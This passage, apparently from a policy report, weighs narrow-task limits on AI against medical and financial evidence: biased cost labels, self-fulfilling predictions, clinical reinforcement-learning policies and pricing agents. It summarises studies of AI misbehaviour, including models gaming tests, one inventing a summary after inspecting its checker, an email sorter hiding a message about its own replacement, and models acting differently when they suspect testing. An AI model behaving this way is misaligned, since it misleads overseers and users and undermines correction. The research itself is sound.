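Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among those same patients would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so doctors were not solely responsible, but the program would still have satisfied a rule that only requires a person to consider each output.

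The case also counts against Rudner and Toner's argument that people will often quickly notice a bad specification in a simple application. Predicting next year's costs is a very simple specification, and most of the industry used it. Researchers noticed the problem only because they had unusual access to the scores, the label and the patients' health records together.

Once researchers had found the bias, it was easy to reduce. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested training the algorithm to predict an index that combined cost and health, instead of cost alone. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the training method.

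### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A good label can also go bad once people act on the model's output. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its formal definition. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$. They replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The model's expected penalty, its performative risk, is then

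$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $Z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's error on it. The parameters $\theta$ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases on which those predictions succeed or fail. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. (Applicants who rearrange their finances to suit a credit score are another instance.)

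Under this definition, a model can be good in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the penalty is well behaved and the outcomes don't react too strongly to the predictions.

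A lending version of their coin-flip example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it used no model, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. The model predicts repayment rates of $\tfrac12+\theta$ for the first group and $\tfrac12-\theta$ for the second. Borrowers with good scores get cheaper loans, so the prediction changes the true rates to $\tfrac12\pm(0.2+0.2\,\theta)$.

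A model trained on the old records predicts rates of 70% and 30% for the two groups. Repeated retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the resulting rates exactly. But the model with the lowest average squared error predicts 83% and 17%, while the resulting rates are 77% and 23%. Its exaggerated forecasts widen the gap between the two groups' rates, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. Its error is therefore 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the retrained model, even though its forecasts are wrong.

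Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate the two ways to score well. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is its possible replacement,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

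A deployed model's errors can shrink through learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or through steering, which means moving the world to where the model's errors are smaller. Ordinary supervised training reduces error only through learning. Keeping the best of several deployed models, as in the yearly comparison of discharge classifiers, rewards both. *Performative Power* (2022) describes how a firm can lower its risk by steering people toward more predictable behavior. Such steering is close to what a ban on RL is meant to prevent, and Perdomo and colleagues remark that any performative prediction problem can be recast as an RL problem.

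An accurate prediction model can harm patients even when nobody is steering the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a medical center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and treats only the patients with a good outlook. But fast-growing tumors, which lower predicted survival, respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

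A hypothetical example shows how a model's AUC can rise when its use harms patients. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive six months, and a model that ranks slow above fast has an AUC of 0.60. The center then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, which excludes the fast-growing group. In the slow-growing group, 70 still survive, but in the fast-growing group only 30 do. The AUC rises to 0.70, although twenty more patients have died.

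Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on what doctors did before the model arrived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier practice of treating either everyone or no one:

| Earlier practice | Practice with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients likely to do well | harm | benefit |
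| Treat no one | Treat only patients likely to do well | benefit | harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | benefit | harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients at high risk | harm | benefit |

The bottom row includes many promising uses of medical AI. If a model finds high-risk patients and treatment saves them, the outcomes it predicted don't happen and its AUC drops. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. In simulations for the preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) also found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1, even with treatments that help on average.

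Checking calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match actual rates, would reveal a change at the cancer center, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumors and now 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model that stays calibrated before and after deployment can't have helped anyone, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

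The trouble is that hospitals usually respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The new model would predict 30% survival, the center would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 30% would survive. The model would then be performatively stable, and nothing in the center's records would contradict it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a similar example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital stops offering ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model puts their chance of survival below 10%, the hospital won't find out if better machines make ECMO worthwhile for these patients. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive a general trade-off between changing the world through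 predictions and learning from the data that follow.

As a remedy, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomized trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. The trial measures whether patients do better, which neither the AUC nor calibration can establish on its own, but it costs far more than a test on old records.

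### Picking the top of a long list

A ranking can fail even when the label is right and nobody's behavior changes, because people act on the top of the list, where the score's errors are concentrated. This selection pressure affects hospital waiting lists as much as drug searches and military target-ranking systems.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average out over the whole list, but the winner's high score comes partly from quality and partly from error, in equal parts on average because the two have equal spreads. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the largest of $N$ draws from such a curve grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. The winner among 60 candidates scores about 3.3 on average and has a true quality of about 1.6,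 while the winner among ten million scores about 7.5 and has a true quality of about 3.75.

So the winner of a longer list falls further short of its score, but it is still a better candidate. Selection backfires only when the errors are worse than this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that taking the top item is always the best choice if the score ranks every candidate correctly, so any harm comes from the score's mistakes. The dangerous mistakes are rare and large, like the bad output that spoiled the best-of-a-hundred draw. If one candidate in 10,000 has such a flaw, a list of 60 has a 0.6% chance of containing one, and a list of ten million will contain about a thousand.

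*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that choose a robot's actions from images and instructions. The model proposed $N$ candidate actions, a verifier scored each for safety and progress on the task, and the robot took the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, the top-scoring action was more often one whose score was too high. Choosing at random among the high scorers, with higher scores more likely to be picked, worked modestly better than always taking the top one. No single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error.

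Drug discovery offers a counterexample at a much larger scale. Docking programs rank molecules by their predicted fit to a protein. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (2026) ranked 2.6 billion molecules against one receptor and compared the results with a ranking of 7 million. The larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and in laboratory tests its top candidates bound more strongly than those from the smaller library. Some also activated or suppressed the receptor at low concentrations, which none from the smaller library measurably did. The comparison is weak because the smaller search led to only 34 laboratory tests, but it fits the bell-curve case better than the rare-flaw case.

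Unlike many users of rankings, the chemists could also test the top-ranked candidates cheaply before relying on them. A hospital that wants to know whether the patients at the top of its list belong there needs outcomes for those particular patients, and a good AUC over the whole list is not a substitute. *Whether or Where?* (2026) develops a similar check for language models, which compares each answer's rank with its true usefulness and requires labeled outcomes.

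### A narrow question for a model trained with RL

A hospital might also get its labels from a general-purpose language model by asking it to answer only "urgent" or "routine". The output is then as narrow as any classifier's, but much of the model's training may have taught it to maximize rewards on mathematics and programming problems.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies how trained reasoning models behave in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. It counts an action as gaming if the action scored highly on the evaluation and the developers or users didn't intend it.

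Three settings involved code or a command line. In two of them, one test for a Python program expected a wrong answer, so a program could pass every test only by gaming the tests. In the third, the model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty, and an invented summary would pass the automatic check. In a fourth setting, the model was a customer-service agent that could withhold its rating link from angry customers. In a fifth, it was a sales agent that could log invalid sales to meet a quota.

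The other three settings are the ones that matter most for a narrow-task mandate, because each allowed only a choice from a short list:

- A multiple-choice question came with a notice that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer.
- Another multiple-choice question offered a harmful or otherwise misaligned action with a high reward and an acceptable action without one.
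- An email assistant marked each message READ or IGNORE, and the system deleted the ignored ones. One message, from the user's colleague, suggested switching to a better email assistant. In a control version, the colleague suggested replacing the user's Slack assistant instead. The gaming rate was how much more often the model ignored the first message than the second.

The email task is binary classification, and its instructions never mention a score. If the model hides the message about its own replacement, it already had a motive to do so before it was given the task.

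The researchers tested leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 4. Every model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings, Grok 4 the most and the two Claude models the least. Average rates were highest on the easier programming problems, the sales task and the multiple-choice question with the revealed score, so restricting a model to a single-letter answer evidently did not prevent gaming.

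To isolate the effect of RL, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before RL training for reasoning and one from after. Gaming was more common after RL in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already been trained on other reasoning models' answers. By type of task, the average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

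These figures are relative, so a 43% increase would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. The pattern makes sense if models learn to game mostly in the kinds of tasks they train on, which here included a lot of code, and carry some of that gaming over to other work. The earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat, which may explain part of the increase. That explanation hardly applies to multiple-choice questions, which any of these models can answer.

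More reasoning slightly increased gaming. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at the high setting, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit cut the rate to nearly zero in the sales task, with smaller effects in the programming tasks. But whoever writes that instruction has to know the exploit in advance, and a hospital sorting referrals generally won't know it.

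A fair objection to the multiple-choice results is that a model that has just read that the grader favors answer C might reasonably conclude that the user wants answer C. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some ambiguity may remain, but argue that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the specification, so the intended behavior can't have been very unclear. The email task is less vulnerable to this objection because its control version requires the same kind of judgment about a different product.

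A mandate that limits a system's outputs usually gives the same result as one that limits its training, but the two can differ on the study's email sorter. The sorter would pass a rule about outputs, and it would fail a rule about training only if that rule counted the RL that the model's developer did before the hospital wrote its first prompt.

### Does a shortcut count as gaming?

By the definition used so far, the X-ray network gamed its specification, because it scored well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Many people would object to that description because the network wasn't looking for a loophole. Training adjusted it to fit fixed labels using any feature that predicted them, whether that was a metal token in the corner of the image or a shadow on the lung.

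In one run of the article task, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script that would check its work, saw that the script tested only the format, and made up a summary in that format. The Lego-stacking arm falls somewhere between the two, because it tried actions until one earned a reward but did not understand the reward it was exploiting.

The difference matters a good deal to whoever has to fix the system. Limiting search or RL would not have fixed the X-ray network or the cost score. The X-ray network needed training data in which hospital and disease weren't correlated, and with equal pneumonia rates across hospitals, its results at the training hospitals and in Indiana were nearly the same (0.739 and 0.732). The cost score needed a new label, and the radiotherapy model needed a trial. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating failures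 like the radiotherapy model's as merely Goodhart's law under another name. The cancer center's experience supports this, since nobody there was trying to raise the model's score.

If designers fix one flaw in a system that searches for high scores, the system may find another, so limiting its options or authority is more dependable than patching. This is the best argument for the mandate, but it applies much less to a frozen classifier.

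Shortcuts can also be hard to patch. Even without the metal token, the X-ray network can still identify the hospital from the rest of the image. But the network behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so a hospital can check for shortcuts with new images and trust the results. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that language models sometimes, though very rarely, write in the middle of a task that they may be in a test. The frequency of these remarks is only a lower bound on how often models recognize a test. A model that can recognize one may behave better during testing than in clinical use.

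## What does the evidence from medicine show?

American medicine already uses AI almost as it would under a narrow-task mandate, although no law there bans reinforcement learning. Most authorized AI devices work on medical images, and regulators expect a model to stay as it was when they reviewed it. Reinforcement learning for treatment is still almost entirely a research subject, and its results so far come from old records and simulations.

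### What the FDA has authorized

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,451 devices authorized by the end of 2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, attributes radiology's lead to how well deep learning suits images. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, sorted 1,016 authorizations by what the AI does. The most common use was quantitative image analysis, though its share had recently declined.

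The list doesn't record how manufacturers trained their models, so we can't tell from it whether any of these devices uses RL. The FDA finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and many summaries barely describe the algorithm.

Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of picking from fixed answers, is easier to track. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative device as of June 2026. In March the agency gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a second designation, for Aidoc's First Read, which drafts report text for chest X-rays.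 In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to evaluate and monitor such devices.

A rule that allowed only labels and orderings would bar both products. A rule against RL might bar them too, since developers commonly use RL to train language models. Regulators may well authorize a device that uses an RL-trained chatbot before one that uses an RL-trained dosing policy.

Manufacturers have tested very few existing AI devices for whether they improve patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and PubMed for every device cleared by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed trials registered under another product name, but even a tenfold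 undercount would mean that only about 2% of devices had been evaluated on such outcomes. The number of clearances therefore shows that narrow devices can pass review, but it is weak evidence that they help patients.

### How approval produced this pattern

Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally sold. The developer of an X-ray classifier can point to an older classifier and test the new one on stored images that radiologists have already labeled. An RL dosing policy is less likely to have a similar product to be compared with, and stored records don't contain the outcomes of doses that nobody gave.

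Review also happens at one point in time. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is based on the assumption that a device will stay largely unchanged, and later changes generally need a new submission. Predetermined change control plans ease this requirement for scheduled retraining, but they are much less suited to a model that changes with every patient. This is the main reason to expect most models to be frozen, although the FDA's list doesn't count frozen models separately.

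None of these rules mentions RL, and an RL policy that met them could be sold. Some RL policies might not even need FDA authorization, because the 21st Century Cures Act excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, such as software that recommends treatment to a professional who can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The exclusion doesn't depend on whether the software learned from labels or from a reward.

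### Treatment policies learned from old records

The best-known attempt to choose treatments with reinforcement learning is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. Its developers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended.

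Differences in how ill the patients were to begin with could explain that finding. If the policy recommends small doses, the patients who received small doses match it, and many of them were less ill at the start. In 2019 Jeter and colleagues examined the treatment plans the policy proposed for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned good treatment at all. Xu and colleagues also criticize the reward. A robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite good care, so a policy rewarded only for the outcome can learn "superstitious" lessons.

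Researchers can do better than comparing patients whose doses matched, but not as much better as the large datasets suggest. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives recorded patient $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose and $\mu$ is the clinicians' probability of choosing it. The policy's estimated result is the weighted average over all patients. One dose that the policy would never have given reduces a patient's weight to zero.

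The best sepsis policy that Xu and colleagues trained agreed with clinicians in 27.7% of hours among survivors. If agreement were independent from hour to hour, only about one patient in 380,000 would match the policy for ten hours in a row, and their sepsis data cover 7,501 patients. Agreement actually comes in streaks, and policies that choose partly at random keep more patients in the average. Still, a small and unusual group of patients can determine the estimate of how well a policy performs.

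The most prominent recent study is OVISS, published by Kalimouttou and colleagues in 2025, which examined when to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors add when norepinephrine alone doesn't maintain a septic patient's blood pressure. From the records of more than 14,000 patients, the researchers estimated that following their reinforcement learning (RL) policy would have reduced the odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 33% of patients would otherwise die, that ratio implies that about 28.5% would die under the policy. The policy favored starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice, according to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

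Doctors did not use the policy to treat any of the patients in that estimate. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data did not include which antibiotics doctors chose or whether they had controlled the source of infection. Doctors who start vasopressin early may also be quicker to give other care.

The E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. For a common outcome like death from septic shock, the usual approximation turns the odds ratio into a risk ratio by taking a square root:

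$$RR\approx\sqrt{1/0.81}\approx1.11,\qquad E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}\approx1.46$$

An unrecorded factor associated with both vasopressin timing and survival by 46% each could explain the whole benefit. Associations of about 27% each would be enough to widen the confidence interval to include no effect.

The OVISS reward also has a possible loophole. The policy lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so twenty reductions cancel out one death, ignoring discounting. Murray and colleagues warn that these small rewards could outweigh the penalty for a death, and note that the study's check with equal weights made death count for even less. They suggest a rerun in which the small rewards can never total more than that penalty. Nobody has shown that the policy exploits this loophole, but its projected benefit is larger than randomized trials of vasopressin-type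 drugs would suggest. Together, those trials give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

Dosing insulin after heart surgery should be an easier problem, because blood glucose shows fairly soon whether a dose was right. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called GLUCOSE on the records of 5,228 patients. It recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day, aiming to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The model learns the range of results that might follow a dose, as well as the average, because a dose with a good average result can still carry a risk of dangerously low glucose.

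On 920 further patients from the same database, the policy's estimated score was 0.0 and the clinicians' was −1.29. On 649 patients from other hospitals, the scores were −0.63 and −1.02, so the policy's lead fell from 1.29 to 0.39. Differences between the patients and hospitals may explain much of the drop. But the researchers trained 200 models and kept the one that looked best on the 920 patients, so some of its score there was probably luck.

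The comparison with experts is more persuasive, though small. Two senior endocrinologists wrote hourly doses for 20 patients after seeing each patient's whole first day, including how glucose responded, while GLUCOSE had data from only the current hour.

| Who chose the doses | Average gap from the endocrinologists, same database | Average gap, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who treated the patients | 1.97 units | 2.24 units |
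| GLUCOSE | 0.90 units | 1.90 units |
| Senior intensivists who saw the whole day | 0.82 units | 1.58 units |

The difference between GLUCOSE and the senior intensivists could be due to chance. GLUCOSE's recommendations differed most from the treating clinicians' doses when blood glucose was around 140 mg/dL, near the bottom of the recommended range for critically ill patients. At that level, the clinicians had given roughly 6 units of insulin on average and GLUCOSE recommended fewer than 2, which would reduce the risk of dangerously low blood glucose. Desman and colleagues call for a silent deployment, in which staff don't see the recommendations, followed by a clinical trial.

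### A trial of two thresholds

A hospital can answer the vasopressin question without RL by choosing two norepinephrine doses at which to start the drug and counting deaths under each. The VASSPR trial does this in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, as Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe in its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*. One strategy starts vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other waits until 0.4. A random draw decided which strategy each hospital used first, and the hospitals then switched every month. Doctors could still depart from the assigned threshold for any patient.

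The trial's main outcome is death from any cause within 28 days. Its design removes most of the doubts about OVISS, because hospitals switch strategies on scheduled dates, so each doctor, whether quick or careful, works under both. The trial also compares two fixed rules directly on the outcome that matters, which leaves little room for a faulty reward.

The VASSPR researchers planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. That corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.77, a slightly larger effect than OVISS projected, so the trial could miss a benefit of the size OVISS projected. It also can't show whether a personalized policy beats a good fixed threshold, because neither group uses such a threshold. OVISS doesn't show this either. Murray and colleagues object that it compared the policy with outdated rules, such as waiting for a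 norepinephrine dose above 0.7, when a fair comparison would use a threshold of about 0.25.

Enrollment was due to end in July 2025. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting, and the results appear to be unpublished. If the lower threshold proves better, the OVISS policy will look more plausible, but hospitals could adopt the threshold without the policy.

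### Rewards that pay for stability

Xu and colleagues make the most direct claim, in their medR study, that a clinical reward encourages gaming. The study covers fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and dialysis intensity for 857. Researchers usually write reward functions for such problems by hand, combining a large reward for survival with small rewards for good vital signs along the way. Xu and colleagues report that a policy can collect the small rewards by keeping a patient in a "safe but non-improving state", much like that of the invented patient whose hospital stay ran to hour 72.

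Their remedy is to pay for change. They define a health score $\Phi$, let a language model write the details for each disease, and reward the discounted difference between one hour's score and the next. Over a stay of $T$ hours, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t\big)=\gamma^T\Phi_T-\Phi_0$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy now loses 0.1 points for each hour a patient stays at a score of 10. The score also shrinks as the stay goes on, and each dose carries a penalty because policies trained on the hand-made rewards tended to give higher doses. In principle, the policy could still gain points by making a patient look well at the last scored hour, but this gives it less opportunity to game the reward than a bonus every hour would.

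The evidence for the gaming is indirect, because nobody observed a policy holding back a patient's recovery. The researchers added up each reward over recorded stays and checked whether the totals tracked survival and efficient improvement, meaning better vital signs with less treatment. The hand-made style of reward often tracked survival well but efficiency poorly. This is good evidence that such a reward would favor stagnation, but it doesn't establish how often a trained policy would exploit that flaw.

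For the trained policies, there are only importance-sampling estimates from past records. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

| Doses chosen by | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Policy rewarded for survival only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Policy with the combined hand-made reward | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
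| medR policy (reward written with GPT-4) | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

The medR policy scores better than the combined-reward policy for sepsis and ventilation, but for dialysis their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. All of these results call for caution, because every policy, including those supposedly gaming their reward, scores far higher than the intensive-care doctors in the top row. The scoring rule also came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the study uses one proxy to evaluate another.

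### An agent that asked fewer questions

Simulated patients avoid that problem because the researcher knows what is wrong with them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical language model, MedGemma 4B, to question a simulated patient and then choose an action. One task was deciding on medication refills, similar to the work Utah's pilot gave Doctronic's system. The others were evaluating chest or abdominal pain and setting the intensity of treatment with an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding.

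Each action has a value that depends on the patient's hidden condition, and each question lowers the score by 0.03. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore scores 0.81. Because the simulation is fully known, a computer can work out the best possible sequence of questions and actions, called the oracle in the study. During RL training, the agent tried each case eight times, and the higher-scoring conversations were made more likely.

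The refill task compares supervised learning with RL most directly. The agent first learned from example conversations and then continued with RL.

| Refill agent | Average score | Score on high-risk patients | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After supervised training | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After supervised training and RL | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

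Supervised training made the agent so careful that it asked healthy patients too many questions. Reinforcement learning then cut the number of questions by more than half and raised the average score, but the score on high-risk patients fell below that of the untrained model. Only 7 of the 60 test patients were high-risk. The averages imply that the other 53 went from about 0.33 to 0.48, which is more than enough to raise the overall average despite a loss of 0.16 on each of the 7. Extra reward for informative questions hardly improved the high-risk score, which reached only 0.043.

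In the diagnostic task, RL started from the untrained model. Over three training runs, the average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but the high-risk score fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8, while the oracle asks about 3.9. The test set contained only two high-risk patients, so the drop in the high-risk score is very weak evidence. The extra reward for informative questions helped more in this task, mainly among the 35 moderate-risk patients. The share of these patients with at least one of twelve attempts close to the oracle rose from 38% to 67%.

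In anticoagulant dosing, RL again halved the number of questions the agent asked, from 2.8 to 1.4, but the score for patients at high risk of clots rose from 0.396 to 0.627. Murphy and Saenz classify this as exploitation because the agent treated aggressively on little information. They may be right, but the best fixed dose already came within 0.075 of the oracle on average, so there was little to gain from asking questions.

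Supervised learning produced the study's worst high-risk result after the researchers deliberately removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the diagnostic training data. The resulting agent had a respectable average of 0.337 but scored −0.285 on the 14 high-risk patients in a larger test of 200. RL with credit for informative questions raised the high-risk score to 0.092, and the agent made fewer terrible decisions. But it also made almost no excellent ones, and the share of high-risk patients for whom any of twelve attempts came close to the oracle fell from 100% to 14%. When the training data contained no high-risk examples, the agent never tried emergency treatment, so RL had no attempts at it to reinforce.

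The refill agent may not have gamed anything. Its training reward and test score were the same formula, and its score improved. The oracle also maximizes that formula, and in the diagnostic task it does so by asking more questions than any agent trained on outcomes alone. So in that task, at least, the shortcut came from training that stopped at an easy improvement, and better optimization might remove it. Anyone who still prefers the supervised refill agent must think the table of values gives too little weight to high-risk patients. In that case the table, which no clinician had validated, is the faulty proxy.

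Except for the diagnosis comparison, which used three runs, most of these results come from a single training run of one small model. The simulated patients always answer clearly and truthfully. The study is good evidence that average performance can improve while performance in rare emergencies gets worse, but it can't reliably show how often that would happen in a clinic.

### When a dose is not a label

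Narrow tasks have helped most where someone can supply the right answer before the model acts, as radiologists do for X-rays. Such models have still had problems with shortcuts, a badly chosen cost label and self-fulfilling predictions, but a hospital can test a frozen classifier on stored images without risk to patients.

Dosing is harder to divide into narrow tasks. The usual narrow substitute is a supervised model that forecasts glucose and leaves insulin decisions to the staff. Desman and colleagues note that such models predict a trend without recommending a sequence of doses. The forecast also depends on patients receiving the same care as past patients, as did the pneumonia model's low-risk rating for patients with asthma. If a nurse withheld insulin because the model predicted normal glucose, that decision could make the prediction wrong. Choosing a dose requires knowing what each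 possible dose would do and which doses will follow it.

Some sequential decisions can still be taught with labels. The endocrinologists who wrote out hourly doses for 20 patients were in effect labeling those cases, and a hospital with enough money could collect thousands of days of expert dosing and train a model to copy it. Murphy and Saenz similarly gave their agents 800 example conversations before reinforcement learning. A model that learns by copying picks up any gaps in the examples, but nobody has to write a reward for that training.

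No such labels exist for vasopressin. Guidelines give no evidence-based threshold for starting it, and practice varies widely between hospitals, so a model trained to copy doctors would learn their disagreement. Under a ban on RL, researchers would lose a way to choose which thresholds to test in trials, since a policy like the one in OVISS can help them do that. They would lose much less if the ban applied only to treating patients and still allowed this kind of research.

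## What does the evidence from finance show?

Trial and error is easier to arrange in finance than in medicine because a bad price usually leads to financial loss, not death. Economists have had reinforcement learning systems compete in thousands of simulated markets, and the systems often earned profits above the competitive level without communicating. Finance also has long experience with narrow scores. Before the 2008 crisis, US mortgage lenders learned to meet the numerical criteria that investors checked while the quality of their loans fell.

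### Two programs that learned not to undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the best-known experiment. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each period both pick one of 15 prices at the same moment. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm sells

$$q_1=\frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}+1}$$

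where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Putting prices into this formula gives each firm's profit per period:

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Typical learned price | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.236 |
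| Price war | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

Neither firm can gain by changing its price alone when both charge the competitive price. At 1.78, either firm could gain by undercutting the other, so the absence of undercutting needs an explanation.

Each firm uses Q-learning. Its program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of prices last period and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of all future profit from charging that price in that situation. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the program updates one cell:

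$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.15 in the main experiment and the discount factor $\delta$ was 0.95. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, though less often over time.

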